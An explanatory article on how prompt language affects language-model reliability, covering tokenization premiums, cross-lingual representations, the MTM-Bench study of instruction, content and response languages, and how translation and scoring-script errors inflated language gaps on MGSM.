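# Does the Language of a Prompt Change How Reliable a Model Is? How to Separate Wording from Technical Content

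## What can go wrong when a question is asked in another language

Large language models learn from very large bodies of text to continue whatever text they receive, and most of them accept questions in dozens of languages. A model that answers a question correctly in English may answer it wrongly in Swahili. To find out how often this happens, researchers write parallel prompts, which are meant to ask exactly the same question in several languages, and compare the answers. The prompt language is the natural language in which a prompt is written. Its technical content is the facts, formulas, code and quantities that anyone would have to know or work out to answer it in any language.

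Here is a dosage problem in English and in French.

> A syrup contains 120 mg of a drug in every 5 mL. A child who weighs 18 kg needs 15 mg per kilogram. How many millilitres is that?

> Un sirop contient 120 mg de médicament pour 5 ml. Un enfant de 18 kg doit recevoir 15 mg par kilogramme. Combien de millilitres cela fait-il ?

The child needs 18 × 15 = 270 mg, and 270 ÷ 120 × 5 = 11.25 mL, which a French speaker writes as 11,25 ml. Suppose a model scores worse on the French version. Any of these could be the reason:

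- The model misread the French. If it drops "par kilogramme" and takes 15 mg as the whole dose, it arrives at 0.625 mL.
- It understood the question but could not recall a fact. That cannot happen here, because the question supplies every number. It could happen if the question named the drug and left out the dose per kilogram.
- It slipped in the arithmetic.
- It is less steady in French, right on some attempts and wrong on others, and the tester asked only once.
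- It found the right quantity and then answered in English, or in teaspoons.
- The translator changed the problem. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found a German arithmetic problem in which a discount on every second glass had become a discount on each additional glass.
- The scoring program misread a correct answer. One widely used script deletes commas before it looks for a number, so 11,25 becomes 1125.

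A bad translation or scoring script is a fault in the test that can make a model seem more reliable in one language than another when it isn't.

### Three stages between question and answer

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, divide the model's part of the work into understanding, reasoning and generating the answer. They studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mostly in English whatever the prompt language. Given a problem in Swahili, such a model first puts its meaning into English, then works through it, then writes the answer in Swahili. In one of their cases, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote in its steps that the Swahili was confusing and continued without the condition that one orange was bad, so its answer would have been wrong even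 if it subtracted correctly.

The wording of the prompt matters when the model reads the question, and the wording of the reply matters when it writes the answer. The technical content is handled between those two stages, through reasoning and, for questions of fact, recall. An understanding failure is an error that comes from misreading the prompt. A knowledge-access failure is an error in which the model understood the question but did not recall a fact that it does recall in another language. Kang and colleagues traced most of the difference between languages in their models to understanding, but they used mathematics and science questions, which depend less on recall than a question about a rare drug would.

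Wording and technical content are hard to separate because technical terms belong to both. A model that fails to connect a Swahili word with the disease it names misreads the word and also cannot use it to recall anything about the disease. The two are easier to separate in programming. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 pieces of Python debugging help into five languages but left names such as TypeError in English, as programmers commonly do, so only the surrounding prose changed.

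### Why some languages are harder for a model

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. Tokens are pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary, which has roughly 100,000 to 260,000 entries in current models. Developers often build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. They start from single bytes, find the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, add the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. Common English words end up as one token each, while words from a language that is scarce in the sample stay in fragments, sometimes as small as single bytes.

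The usual measure of how a language affects token count is the tokenisation premium, the number of tokens a text needs in that language divided by the number its English version needs. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) computed this premium for professionally translated news, using the tokenisers of widely used models.

| Language | Lowest premium | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.31 (Mistral) | 1.58 (Llama 3) |
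| Simplified Chinese | 0.95 (DeepSeek) | 1.40 (Mistral) |
| Hindi | 1.34 (Gemma 3) | 4.56 (Qwen3) |
| Khmer | 2.43 (Gemma 3) | 14.32 (Mistral) |

The spread within each row matters as much as the differences between rows, because the premium depends on both the language and the tokenizer. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports premiums of 1.54 for Swahili and 7.36 for Amharic on the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, but only 2.47 for Amharic on that of Google's Gemma 4. Somide compares tokens per word, so languages that use fewer, longer words in a sentence get a higher premium than they would on Serval's count. The premium also applies to technical text. In the Python material of Roy and colleagues, Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokenizer and 4.5 times as many on Qwen2.5's. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, the premium was even higher for items with little English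 left in them.

Users pay for the extra tokens because providers charge by the token. The extra tokens also take up space in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Roy and colleagues estimate that a window of 128,000 tokens holds only as much text in Bengali as about 82,000 tokens would hold in English. This hardly matters for a short dosage question, but for a long manual it may determine whether the relevant page fits.

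It is much less clear whether extra tokens also cause wrong answers. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin and colleagues (2025) compared ten models on 16 African languages and found that more tokens per word went with lower accuracy, but the association was statistically significant in only about half of their tests. Somide's figures for GPT-4o include some exceptions to this pattern. For example, Wolof has a lower token premium than Xhosa (1.52 versus 2.22) but also a lower average accuracy on three tests (37.0% versus 63.1%). A shortage of training text could cause both the extra tokens and the errors, in which case a better tokenizer alone would not fix the errors.

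Text in many languages is much scarcer than text in English. English is the language of 49.5% of websites, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates shares of web pages instead of sites, and puts English near 20%, Chinese at 19% and Hindi under 4%. The text a developer selects for training can be more lopsided than either estimate. English made up 78% of the training text of PaLM, a 2022 Google model, while Swahili made up 0.005%.

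A high-resource language has a lot of text available for training, and a low-resource language has little. Researchers draw the line in different places. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) sets it at 0.1% of the training text, which puts Bengali among the underrepresented languages, while Kang and colleagues place Bengali in a middle group. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how well a language is served. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) singles out Hindi, Bengali and Urdu as widely spoken but badly tokenized, possibly because many of their speakers write in English online.

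### How much languages share inside a model

A model evidently draws on what it learned in one language when it works in another, because it would know almost nothing in Swahili if it relied on Swahili text alone. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the token into a new list of numbers, called the token's internal representation. When the English and Swahili words for "dose" lead to similar numbers midway through the stack, the model can use what it learned about doses from English text to answer a question in Swahili.

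There is good evidence that models share some internal processing across languages. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that the same prompt in three languages activates similar circuits in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku (Willison's note on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). The shared part often looks like English. *LinguaMap* (2026) lists several studies in which models appeared to pass through English-like representations even when neither the question nor the answer was in English. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), high-resource languages stayed closer to English inside the model, but the correct answer emerged across the layers in much the same way whatever the language.

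Whether a model appears to think in English depends partly on the probe used, so it is too early to conclude that models do. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied different probes to the same internal states. One probe forces a middle layer to produce words at once, and those words are often English. Another identifies which language's typical region of number space a state falls in, and it finds much less English. The pull towards English was also strong in the older Llama 2 but weaker in Apertus, a model with broader multilingual training. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports circuits shared across languages even in models whose training had no dominant language.

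The sharing is also incomplete. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran parallel Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences through a small Llama model and averaged the model's internal values for each sentence. In the first, middle and last layers, about 99% of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language. This is evidence against a middle region where language is no longer represented, though the languages could still share a common meaning, since a representation can carry both language and meaning. With only partial sharing, a model may hold a fact but miss it when the question is asked in another language. Finding out how often that happens requires checking the model's answers.

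### What to measure

"Reliable" covers four things that a tester can measure separately. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly.

Consistency concerns repeated attempts at one prompt. Models usually pick each next token partly at random, so a model may answer the syrup question with 11.25 on one run and 1.125 on the next. A prompt's pass rate is the share of attempts that are correct. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, ran every prompt ten times, so three correct answers gave a pass rate of 0.3. Response variance is how much the answers differ between attempts, whether or not they are correct. A model that gives the wrong answer 1.125 all ten times has no response variance and a pass rate of zero.

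Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 90% confident, it is right nine times in ten. For a nurse checking a dose, a wrong answer is a smaller problem if it comes with a warning than if it is stated confidently. A method that extracts good confidence estimates in English may not work as well in other languages. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the layers with the most useful confidence signals overlapped among related languages, but much less between English and Indic or African languages.

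Fourth, the model may not follow the requested form, which includes the language of the reply, the unit and the number format. Martins and Dunn point to earlier work on "language confusion", in which a model fails to keep to the language the situation calls for. The model's arithmetic can still be correct when this happens, so a scorer who checks only the number will miss the error.

Most comparisons start from accuracy and report the language gap, which is accuracy in a reference language minus accuracy in another language on parallel prompts:

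gap(L) = accuracy(reference) − accuracy(L)

Suppose a model answers 240 of 250 questions correctly in English (96.0%) and 228 of the same 250 in French (91.2%). The gap is 4.8 percentage points, or 12 questions. This is a net difference, so the model's results may differ on more than 12 questions. For example, it may have failed 20 questions in French that it solved in English, and solved 8 in French that it failed in English.

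The reference language is usually English, though Kang and colleagues use whichever language the model scores best in. For questions of fact, a better choice is often the source language, the one in which the model mostly learned the fact. The language in which the tester asks the question is called the target language. Some publishers report a ratio instead of a difference. If a model scores 80% in English and "98.5% of its English score" in Yoruba, its Yoruba score is 78.8%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

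### From MGSM to the present disagreement

Modern comparisons of this kind began in 2022 with MGSM, the Multilingual Grade School Math test. Shi and colleagues had professional translators translate 250 English word problems into ten languages, including German, Telugu and Swahili. The best model they tested, PaLM with 540 billion parameters, averaged 48.1% when it reasoned in the language of the question, 51.3% when it reasoned in English, and 55.0% when Google Translate first translated the question into English. They suggested English reasoning steps as a useful baseline for later work, and translating or reasoning in English became a common remedy. Peter and colleagues note that recent models average above 90% on MGSM, and they found that most of the remaining gap between languages disappeared once they corrected the translations and the scoring.

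People now hold three different expectations about what a new comparison will find. One of them, that English is always safest, was too strong even in 2022. PaLM did slightly better on the Thai problems when it worked in Thai (52.8%) than after translation into English (50.8%), although the difference was only five problems out of 250. The expectation has some basis, because most of the training text is in English, the shared representations often lean towards it, and the gains from translation in 2022 were sometimes very large. GPT-3, for example, went from 0.4% to 42.8% on the Telugu problems.

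Others expect the user's own language to work best. Translating a question into English can drop a condition, and a user who cannot read English cannot check the result. Peter and colleagues cite work from 2024 which found that translating into English is not always best, especially for models with broad multilingual training and for questions tied to a particular culture. Some facts are also likely to appear in a model's training data mainly in Korean or Hindi, so asking about them in English may work less well.

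The newest expectation is that the choice of language no longer matters for strong models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores on Global-MMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 94.0% and 87.0%, so the expectation depends heavily on how strong the model is. The models ran at their highest reasoning effort. Up to 1.7% of the questions behind a score were dropped because a safety filter blocked them or the model gave no answer, so differences of a point or less are hard to interpret.

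Bajpai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reasoning. On the repaired MGSM and a multilingual science and knowledge exam, they consider the transfer from English to other languages nearly solved. Even so, the Gemini models they examined produced about 5% more reasoning text for non-English prompts on MGSM, and 15 to 20% more in most other settings. They found no comparable progress over time on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from what it retained in training. They tested this by taking facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and asking for them in eleven others.

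## Choosing which part of the prompt changes language

Translating a closed-book question involves few choices because the prompt contains little besides the question. Most prompts used in practice have more parts, which can be in different languages. Suppose a nurse in Lyon pastes the English label of a syrup into a chat window, asks in French for the dose, and requests the reply in Arabic for the child's parents. The instruction language is French, the content language is English, and the response language is Arabic. Anyone testing whether a model is less reliable "in French" has to decide which of the three to put into French, because each choice makes a different experiment.

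"Translating the prompt" can mean changing different parts of it, as three studies show. Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani, in *Does Math Reason the Same Across Languages?*, translated maths problems into German, French and Luxembourgish and kept the same prompting setup. When the open model Qwen3-32B had to answer directly, it solved 78.1% of one set of school problems in English and 33.5% in Luxembourgish. The researchers note that their study does not isolate the cause of this gap. Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, left the pupils' questions in Hindi or Czech and switched only the surrounding instructions between that language and English. Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *One ruler to measure them all*, changed the instructions and a book-length text together.

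### Running every combination

Suppose a tester switches the instruction, content and response from English to French together, and the score falls by five points. Any one of the three changes could have caused the fall. One change could also have caused a large loss that another partly offset, or the problem could arise only when two of the parts are both in French. To tell these explanations apart, the tester also has to run the mixed versions. Two languages give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and three languages give 27. Statisticians call a design fully crossed when it includes every combination.

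This design is balanced. With three languages, nine combinations have an English instruction and nine have a Spanish one, and both sets contain the same nine pairings of content and response language. If the translations are faithful and the two sets' averages differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the language of the instruction.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, built a test of this kind, MTM-Bench, in English, Spanish and Chinese. They wrote 30 base items for each of three families of task:

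- In semantic reversal, a text seems to praise something that its author is in fact criticising, and the model must report the author's real view.
- In final-state extraction, a notice mentions several times, rooms or deadlines, and only the last valid one counts.
- In language purity, the model must describe a change, such as a workshop moving from Room 401 to Room 327, entirely in the response language.

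Names, dates and room numbers stayed the same while the rest of each item changed language. The 90 items in 27 combinations make 2,430 prompts, and each of the 20 models answered every prompt once.

Every reply received three scores of 0 or 1, for correct meaning, for the right response language, and for the form that the instruction asked for, such as a single sentence. Joint success is their product:

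joint success = meaning × language × form

A reply scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 if it names the right room in Chinese but adds an explanation when the instruction asked for only the room. Under the strict language rule, "Room 327" fails in a Chinese reply because "Room" is English, but "327" and "327室" pass.

Averaged over the 20 models, the scores were 0.893 for meaning, 0.905 for language, 0.880 for form and 0.745 for joint success. If the three kinds of failure were independent, joint success would be 0.893 × 0.905 × 0.880 = 0.711. The actual figure is higher because the failures tend to occur together. GPT-5.3-Codex had the best meaning score (0.938) but came eighth on joint success because it broke the form rules more often than most of the models above it.

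### Which role matters most

For each language and each role, this table gives joint success averaged over the nine combinations in which the language plays that role.

| Language | As instruction | As content | As response |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.744 | 0.729 | 0.819 |
| Spanish | 0.755 | 0.758 | 0.711 |
| Chinese | 0.737 | 0.750 | 0.706 |
| Range (best minus worst) | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.113 |

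The response language matters far more than the other two. Some of its effect comes from replies that don't stay in the requested language. English replies passed the language check 96.5% of the time, compared with 86.0% for Chinese replies. Spanish replies in the language-purity tasks often kept English words such as "Room" and "Hall".

The meaning score also fell, from 0.942 for English replies to 0.851 for Chinese ones, which is more worrying for technical content. The scoring may explain part of that drop. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged meaning in two of the three families. Zhan and colleagues checked 1,022 replies they had marked for closer review and agreed with the meaning score on 96.1% of the English replies but only 89.3% of the Chinese ones.

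The penalty also depended on the task. In final-state extraction, where the answer is a time, a place or a name, joint success was 0.743 for English replies and 0.746 for Chinese. Of the three task families, this one is closest to a technical question with a short answer, and a fixed program checked the meaning of the answers. Models mainly failed on form, because they kept adding words to answers that should have contained only the final value.

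### Why an interval above zero can prove little

Zhan and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for each range by recomputing the range on resampled sets of items. The interval is 0.083 to 0.156 for the response language and 0.006 to 0.033 for the instruction language. The instruction-language interval excludes zero, but that may not mean the instruction language has a small, real effect.

An interval above zero for the range doesn't show that language has an effect. The range is the best language's average minus the worst language's average, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if all three languages tie exactly. Averages that differ only by chance still have a positive range. Each resampled set of items also gives a positive range, so the interval lies above zero even if language has no effect.

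Comparing two languages chosen in advance avoids this problem, because the difference can be positive or negative. Zhan and colleagues made such comparisons using a regression that accounts for differences between models and between items. The regression estimates how much joint success changes when Spanish or Chinese replaces English in one role.

| Change from English | Effect on joint success | 95% interval |
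|---|---|---|
| Instruction in Spanish | +0.011 | −0.005 to 0.026 |
| Instruction in Chinese | −0.007 | −0.026 to 0.012 |
| Content in Spanish | +0.029 | 0.011 to 0.047 |
| Content in Chinese | +0.021 | −0.003 to 0.044 |
| Response in Spanish | −0.108 | −0.147 to −0.070 |
| Response in Chinese | −0.113 | −0.153 to −0.073 |

Both intervals for the instruction language include zero. Their width suggests that chance alone would produce a range of about 0.01 among three instruction languages that did not differ, and the observed range is 0.018. The results are compatible with no effect or with an advantage of about two points for one language, but they make a large advantage unlikely. All the contrasts use English as the reference, so there is no interval for the difference between Spanish and Chinese, which is the largest of the three.

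English content did slightly worse than Spanish content, which is evidence against the idea that English is always safest. A model that has just read an English notice may carry English words into a Spanish or Chinese reply. That would explain why the language score was lower after English content (0.889) than after Spanish content (0.928).

### Which language, or whether the languages match

A developer may still need to consider the instruction language even though its range is small. Each instruction language matches both the content and the response in only one of its nine combinations. If mixing languages did harm, it would therefore lower all three averages by the same amount and leave the range at zero. To see the effect of mixing, a developer has to group the combinations by which parts share a language.

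| Which part differs | Combinations | Meaning | Language | Form | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.920 | 0.975 | 0.910 | 0.829 |
| Only the instruction | 6 | 0.909 | 0.939 | 0.888 | 0.795 |
| Only the content | 6 | 0.890 | 0.913 | 0.891 | 0.746 |
| Only the response | 6 | 0.880 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.694 |
| All three differ | 6 | 0.878 | 0.871 | 0.864 | 0.705 |

Each row uses English, Spanish and Chinese equally often in every role, so the differences between rows come from mixing languages. Writing the instruction in a different language from everything else lowers joint success by 3.4 points, even though the instruction's language hardly matters on average.

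The order of the rows is easier to understand by looking at which parts of the prompt share a language with the response. When only the instruction or only the content differs, the response still shares a language with the other. In the last two rows it shares a language with neither, so the model has to write in a language it has not just read. The language score falls most. When only the response differs, it drops from 0.975 to 0.860, while the meaning score drops from 0.920 to 0.880.

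Adding a third language did not lower joint success further on average. Joint success was 0.705 with three languages and 0.694 when only the response language differed. But 7 of the 20 models did better when only the response language differed, so there is no reason to think that three languages are easier than two.

These figures may not apply to other languages, longer prompts or newer models. English, Spanish and Chinese all have plenty of training text, so an instruction in Swahili could reduce reliability much more. The prompts were short, and the models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran without optional reasoning and have since been overtaken by newer ones. Human reviewers also changed 7.3% of the routine scores they checked. Errors of that size don't distort the comparison if they affect all languages equally, but they are a reason to distrust any difference of a point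 or two.

A tester who cannot test every combination can start with the one users will encounter and change one part at a time. For the nurse in Lyon, that means testing the original prompt, a version with an English instruction, a version with a French label, and a version that asks for a French reply. Testing only these four prompts will miss any effect that appears only when two parts change together.

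### A cue that changes along with the language

Crossing the languages helps only if nothing else changes with them. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, put 68 questions about ethics, culture, health and social life to five models, in English and in Norwegian, and asked for replies in either language. These are the average lengths in words:

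| Question | Reply in English | Reply in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 428 | 204 |
| In Norwegian | 268 | 345 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that asking a question in Norwegian shortens an English reply by 37%, from 428 words to 268. They call this comparison free of confounds because both replies are in English. But the two prompts differed in more than the language of the question. The English question stood alone because it needed no instruction to get an English reply, while the Norwegian question was preceded by "svar på engelsk:" (answer in English). That instruction could account for the 37%, since a model may write less when given a direct order about its answer, whatever language the question is in. They acknowledge in an appendix that their four conditions differ in more than language.

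An easy remedy is to state the required response language in every condition, including those where the model would have chosen it unprompted. In this study, the cue was in the same language as the question, so the effect of the cue's language also cannot be separated from that of the question's. Writing the cue in both English and Norwegian for each question would separate the two effects.

Reply length was another problem, because most of the models had to stop after 1,000 tokens and Norwegian needs more tokens than English for the same text. Of 110 replies that broke off without final punctuation, 58 were Norwegian replies to Norwegian questions. Norwegian replies to an English question had 52% fewer words than English replies, but only 25% fewer tokens.

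The study measured length and similarity of content but did not measure accuracy. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku received the same English question about infant formula twice. It recommended brands sold in the United States, such as Similac and Enfamil, when replying in English, and brands for the Norwegian market when replying in Norwegian. The response language acted as a hint about where the reader lives. Both replies may be good advice, but using a single answer key when scoring correctness would count one of them as wrong.

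### English instructions or the language of the question

Developers whose users write in many languages often need to decide only whether to keep one set of instructions in English or translate it into each user's language.

A few years ago, translating only the instruction could change many of a model's answers. *Separating form and meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether two English sentences meant the same thing. When the identical prompt was repeated, the model gave the same answer 99% of the time. When only the instruction was translated, its answers matched the original ones 93% of the time for German and 91% for Chinese. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, agreement fell from 98% for a repeated prompt to 81% for German and 77% for Chinese.

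Those percentages count changed answers, some of which may be improvements. The accuracy losses of about ten points from this period came from larger changes to the prompt. When Ohmer and colleagues had the model translate both the instruction and the sentences of the harder task from English into German or Chinese, accuracy fell from 71% to 60%. Translating the German version into English raised accuracy from 48% to 65%. They attribute such gains largely to the instruction, because GPT-3.5 performed worse with German instructions than with German sentences.

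Newer evidence points both ways. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, studied system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before whatever the user writes. They tried 1,000 of them on three small open models, with exam, mathematics and moral-judgement questions in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. System prompts in English did slightly worse than translated ones on all four of their measures:

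- average accuracy
- how much accuracy varied between languages
- how often a model gave the same answer in every language
- how much reply length varied between languages

They report that the results for the two measures of variation are statistically significant, and they call the overall drop marginal. The instructions in a system prompt seem to have mattered more than its language, since an automatic search for better prompts improved all four measures by 5 to 10%. Prompts that specified which language or mixture of languages to use tended to lower accuracy.

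Gupta and colleagues found the opposite. They tested six models in Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech on teaching tasks, such as identifying the misconception behind a pupil's wrong answer or choosing the feedback that fitted it. Accuracy averaged 71.6% with English instructions and 66.2% with translated ones, but the results were very uneven. These averages exclude a tutoring task for which they used only the original prompts.

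| Task, language and model | English instructions | Translated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, Czech, GPT-4o | 96.9% | 96.6% |
| Misconceptions, Czech, Mistral Large | 94.5% | 41.0% |
| Misconceptions, Ukrainian, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.9% | 56.6% |
| Feedback, Hindi, GPT-4o | 48.7% | 32.1% |
| Feedback, Ukrainian, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.8% | 52.8% |
| Grading translations, Telugu, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9% | 82.1% |

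On the misconception task, GPT-4o averaged 95.5% across the six languages with either kind of instruction. Mistral Large's average fell from 92.6% to 70.0%, with nearly all of the drop in Farsi, Telugu and Czech. A few large drops like these account for much of the overall loss, so the 5.4-point average is a poor guide to how much any particular model will lose. The accuracy figures can't show whether Mistral misread the Czech instructions or answered in a form the scoring did not recognise.

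Two other things changed along with the instruction language. People who knew the languages checked the machine-translated instructions, but Gupta and colleagues note that these may still read unnaturally. The models also had to explain their reasoning before choosing an answer, and English instructions kept that reasoning in English. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the language of reasoning, which a tester can control separately by asking the model to reason in a specific language.

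The two studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. They used different models and different kinds of instruction, and in the teaching study, most of the differences with the better models were small. Two findings from 2025 also suggest that no general rule exists. *Evaluating the Effect of Prompt Language on LLM-based Translation* (Bove, Di Cataldo and Maestroni) reports that Enomoto and colleagues found that the better instruction language depends on the task. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (Lai and Li, 2026) reports that Mondshine and colleagues found that putting selected parts of a prompt into English generally worked better than putting in all or none of it.

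### Two translation experiments that seem to disagree

Translation is a convenient task for testing the effect of instruction language. The source text fixes the content language and the requested translation fixes the response language, so only the language of the instruction can vary.

Lai and Li had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper El País into Chinese, with instructions in Chinese, Spanish or English and four levels of briefing. Two professional translators agreed on a list of errors for each of the 48 translations and turned it into a score out of 10. The average was 8.33 with either Spanish or English instructions and 8.20 with Chinese, and none of the differences was significant. The content of the instructions made more difference, with a bare request scoring 7.84 and a brief that gave the translator's role, the publication and the audience scoring 8.66.

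Bove and colleagues had GPT-5.1 translate 40 advertising and biomedical texts between Spanish and Italian, with instructions in either English or the target language. In each of four experiments, ten or eleven translators, lecturers and graduates compared pairs of translations and chose the better starting point for further editing. Those who had a preference chose the version from target-language instructions with an estimated probability of 0.646, significantly above 0.5.

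Both results can be true. An error score may miss small differences that decide a side-by-side comparison, and 16 translations per instruction language are too few to detect a slight advantage. The design of the Spanish-Italian study also made such an advantage easier to find. Bove and colleagues tried three instruction templates, measured how much the translations differed, and showed the judges only those from the most detailed template, where the differences were largest. Even with that template, the two versions of advertising texts translated from Italian into Spanish differed by only about 6% of their characters, compared with about 2% for a bare request.

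The probability of 0.646 also excludes judgements of no preference. Of the 420 judgements, 198 favoured target-language instructions, 124 favoured English ones and 98 favoured neither. The study also used only one English wording of each brief. A second English wording might have changed the translation as much as the Spanish or Italian one did, in which case the judges were reacting to the rewording rather than the language. Any study of instruction language can control for this by including an English paraphrase, which takes little extra work.

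When a recent model translates between well-resourced European languages, the language of the instructions makes little practical difference. Writing them in the target language may give a slightly better draft, but a fuller brief is a more reliable way to improve it.

### Is Polish the best language for prompts?

The popular claim that models work best when people prompt them in Polish comes from OneRuler, a test Kim and colleagues built to measure how well models handle very long texts in 26 languages. They hid one or more sentences in a book, each giving a "magic number" for some word, and asked models for the number. Polish had the highest average accuracy, at 88%. English was sixth at 83.9%, and Chinese was fourth from the bottom at 62.1%.

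The ranking covers only this search task at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, not reasoning problems, factual questions or short prompts. In another OneRuler task, finding the most frequent words in a long list, even English averaged 36.4% on the easier version, and no model could do the harder one.

The prompts were not parallel either, because each language had its own book, and a book's content can affect the answers. Qwen2.5-7B once returned 1600 as the magic number from the German book, in which a character lives at an altitude of 1600 metres. Each average covers up to 3,000 answers, but all the Polish answers come from one book, so more answers from that book would not show whether it was an easy one.

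One model may account for much of the gap between Polish and English. At 128,000 tokens, OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 92% in Polish and 67% in English. Averaged over the six models compared, that 25-point difference adds about four points to the gap at that length. The overall gap between the two languages is 4.1 points. o3-mini-high often answered that no number existed when there was one. The instructions included a sentence allowing "none" as an answer, and adding that sentence lowered accuracy on the simplest version of the task by 32% at the greatest length.

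Kim and colleagues also had to define "equal length" across languages. They gave each model the same number of tokens in every language, so languages with a high tokenisation premium got less text. They repeated the test with the same text for every model, and the ranking of languages did not change much.

A smaller part of the study tested instruction language directly by combining English, Polish and Korean instructions with books in the same three languages. With an English book of 64,000 tokens, changing the instructions from English to Korean lowered accuracy from 91% to 71%. With a Korean book of 128,000 tokens, changing them from Korean to English raised accuracy from 61% to 78%.

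These effects are about ten times the size of the range for instruction language in MTM-Bench. Models did best on MTM-Bench when all the languages matched, but here they did worse with Korean instructions and a Korean book than with English instructions and the same book. The models here were older, the texts were far longer, and the instructions contained the sentence about "none", which models could easily apply too readily. If they handled the Korean version of that sentence less well, it alone could have caused many wrong answers. Testers can check for this by counting how often models answer "none" in each instruction language when the text contains the number.

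## Checking the translations and the scoring

A few faulty translations or misread answers can create a large apparent gap between languages. Suppose a model solves 96% of sound questions in both languages, but a translator has altered one in ten French questions so that the correct answer no longer matches the key. The French score drops to 0.9 × 96% = 86.4%, and the tester reports a 9.6-point gap that comes entirely from the translation errors.

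A translation fault can also hide a real difference in performance between languages. If the French wording gives away some of the answers, a model that is weak in French may still score as well in French as it does in English.

### How a gap of 17.6 points shrank to 1.2

In November 2025, Peter and colleagues at Google ran eleven models on the original MGSM problems. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English and 95.2% in Swahili, a low-resource language, but only 80.0% in French. All eleven models did worse in French than in Russian. Because it is unlikely that every model is weak in French, the test itself may be at fault.

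Some of the professional translations had changed the problem. These are German examples, with the German put back into English:

| English original | What the German says |
|---|---|
| girls who are not in the girl scouts | girls who are in the girl scouts |
| round prices to the nearest dollar | round prices up to the next dollar |
| an orange costs 5 less than a watermelon | an orange costs 5 times less |
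| on Tuesday he walked | on Thursday he walked |

A price of $4.30 rounds to $4 under the English rule and $5 under the German one, so a model that follows the German correctly gets the sum wrong. Most models still solved the problem whose translation had the wrong weekday because they inferred the intended meaning, so only a person reading the translations could find that error.

Some of the English originals were faulty too, and Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250. One asks how many quilt blocks a man has, with one for each holiday, if he has taken four holidays a year since he was 23 and is now 34. The answer is 44 or 48, depending on whether both end years count. Another asks how long it takes to prepare 60 potatoes at 95 seconds each, but doesn't specify whether to answer in seconds (5,700) or minutes (95). A translator may resolve such an ambiguity without noticing, which makes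 the question clearer in one language than in another.

The scoring caused even more trouble in French. The original script came from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning tests. The script searches the reply for a fixed phrase in the language of the question, such as "Answer", deletes every comma after it, and takes the last number. It treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops any trailing zeros after it. These rules work for English but not for the number formats of many other languages.

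| Number in the reply | Meaning | Script's result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | two thousand | 2000 |
| 2.000 | two thousand | 2 |
| 2 000 | two thousand | 000 |
| 18,00 | eighteen | 1800 |

Bengali has its own digits, and Google's Gemma models often used them in Bengali replies. The script didn't match those digits to the key. Peter and colleagues wrote a replacement that converts Bengali digits, allows for local separators, and takes the last number anywhere in the reply. It also drops two zeros after a comma or full stop, on the assumption that they belong to a price. This works on MGSM because every answer is a whole number, but Peter and colleagues warn other testers to revise the replacement for new tasks.

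They scored each model with and without each repair. These are GPT-5's results in French:

| | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original script | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| New script | 90.0% | 98.4% |

The new scoring script, which reads the numbers correctly, raises the score on the translated questions from 80.0% to 90.0%. Correcting the questions then raises it to 98.4%. The English score rises from 97.6% to 99.6% because the English originals were corrected too. The gap between the two scores therefore falls from 17.6 points to 7.6 with the new script, and to 1.2 with both repairs. The remaining gap is three questions out of 250, which is small enough to be chance.

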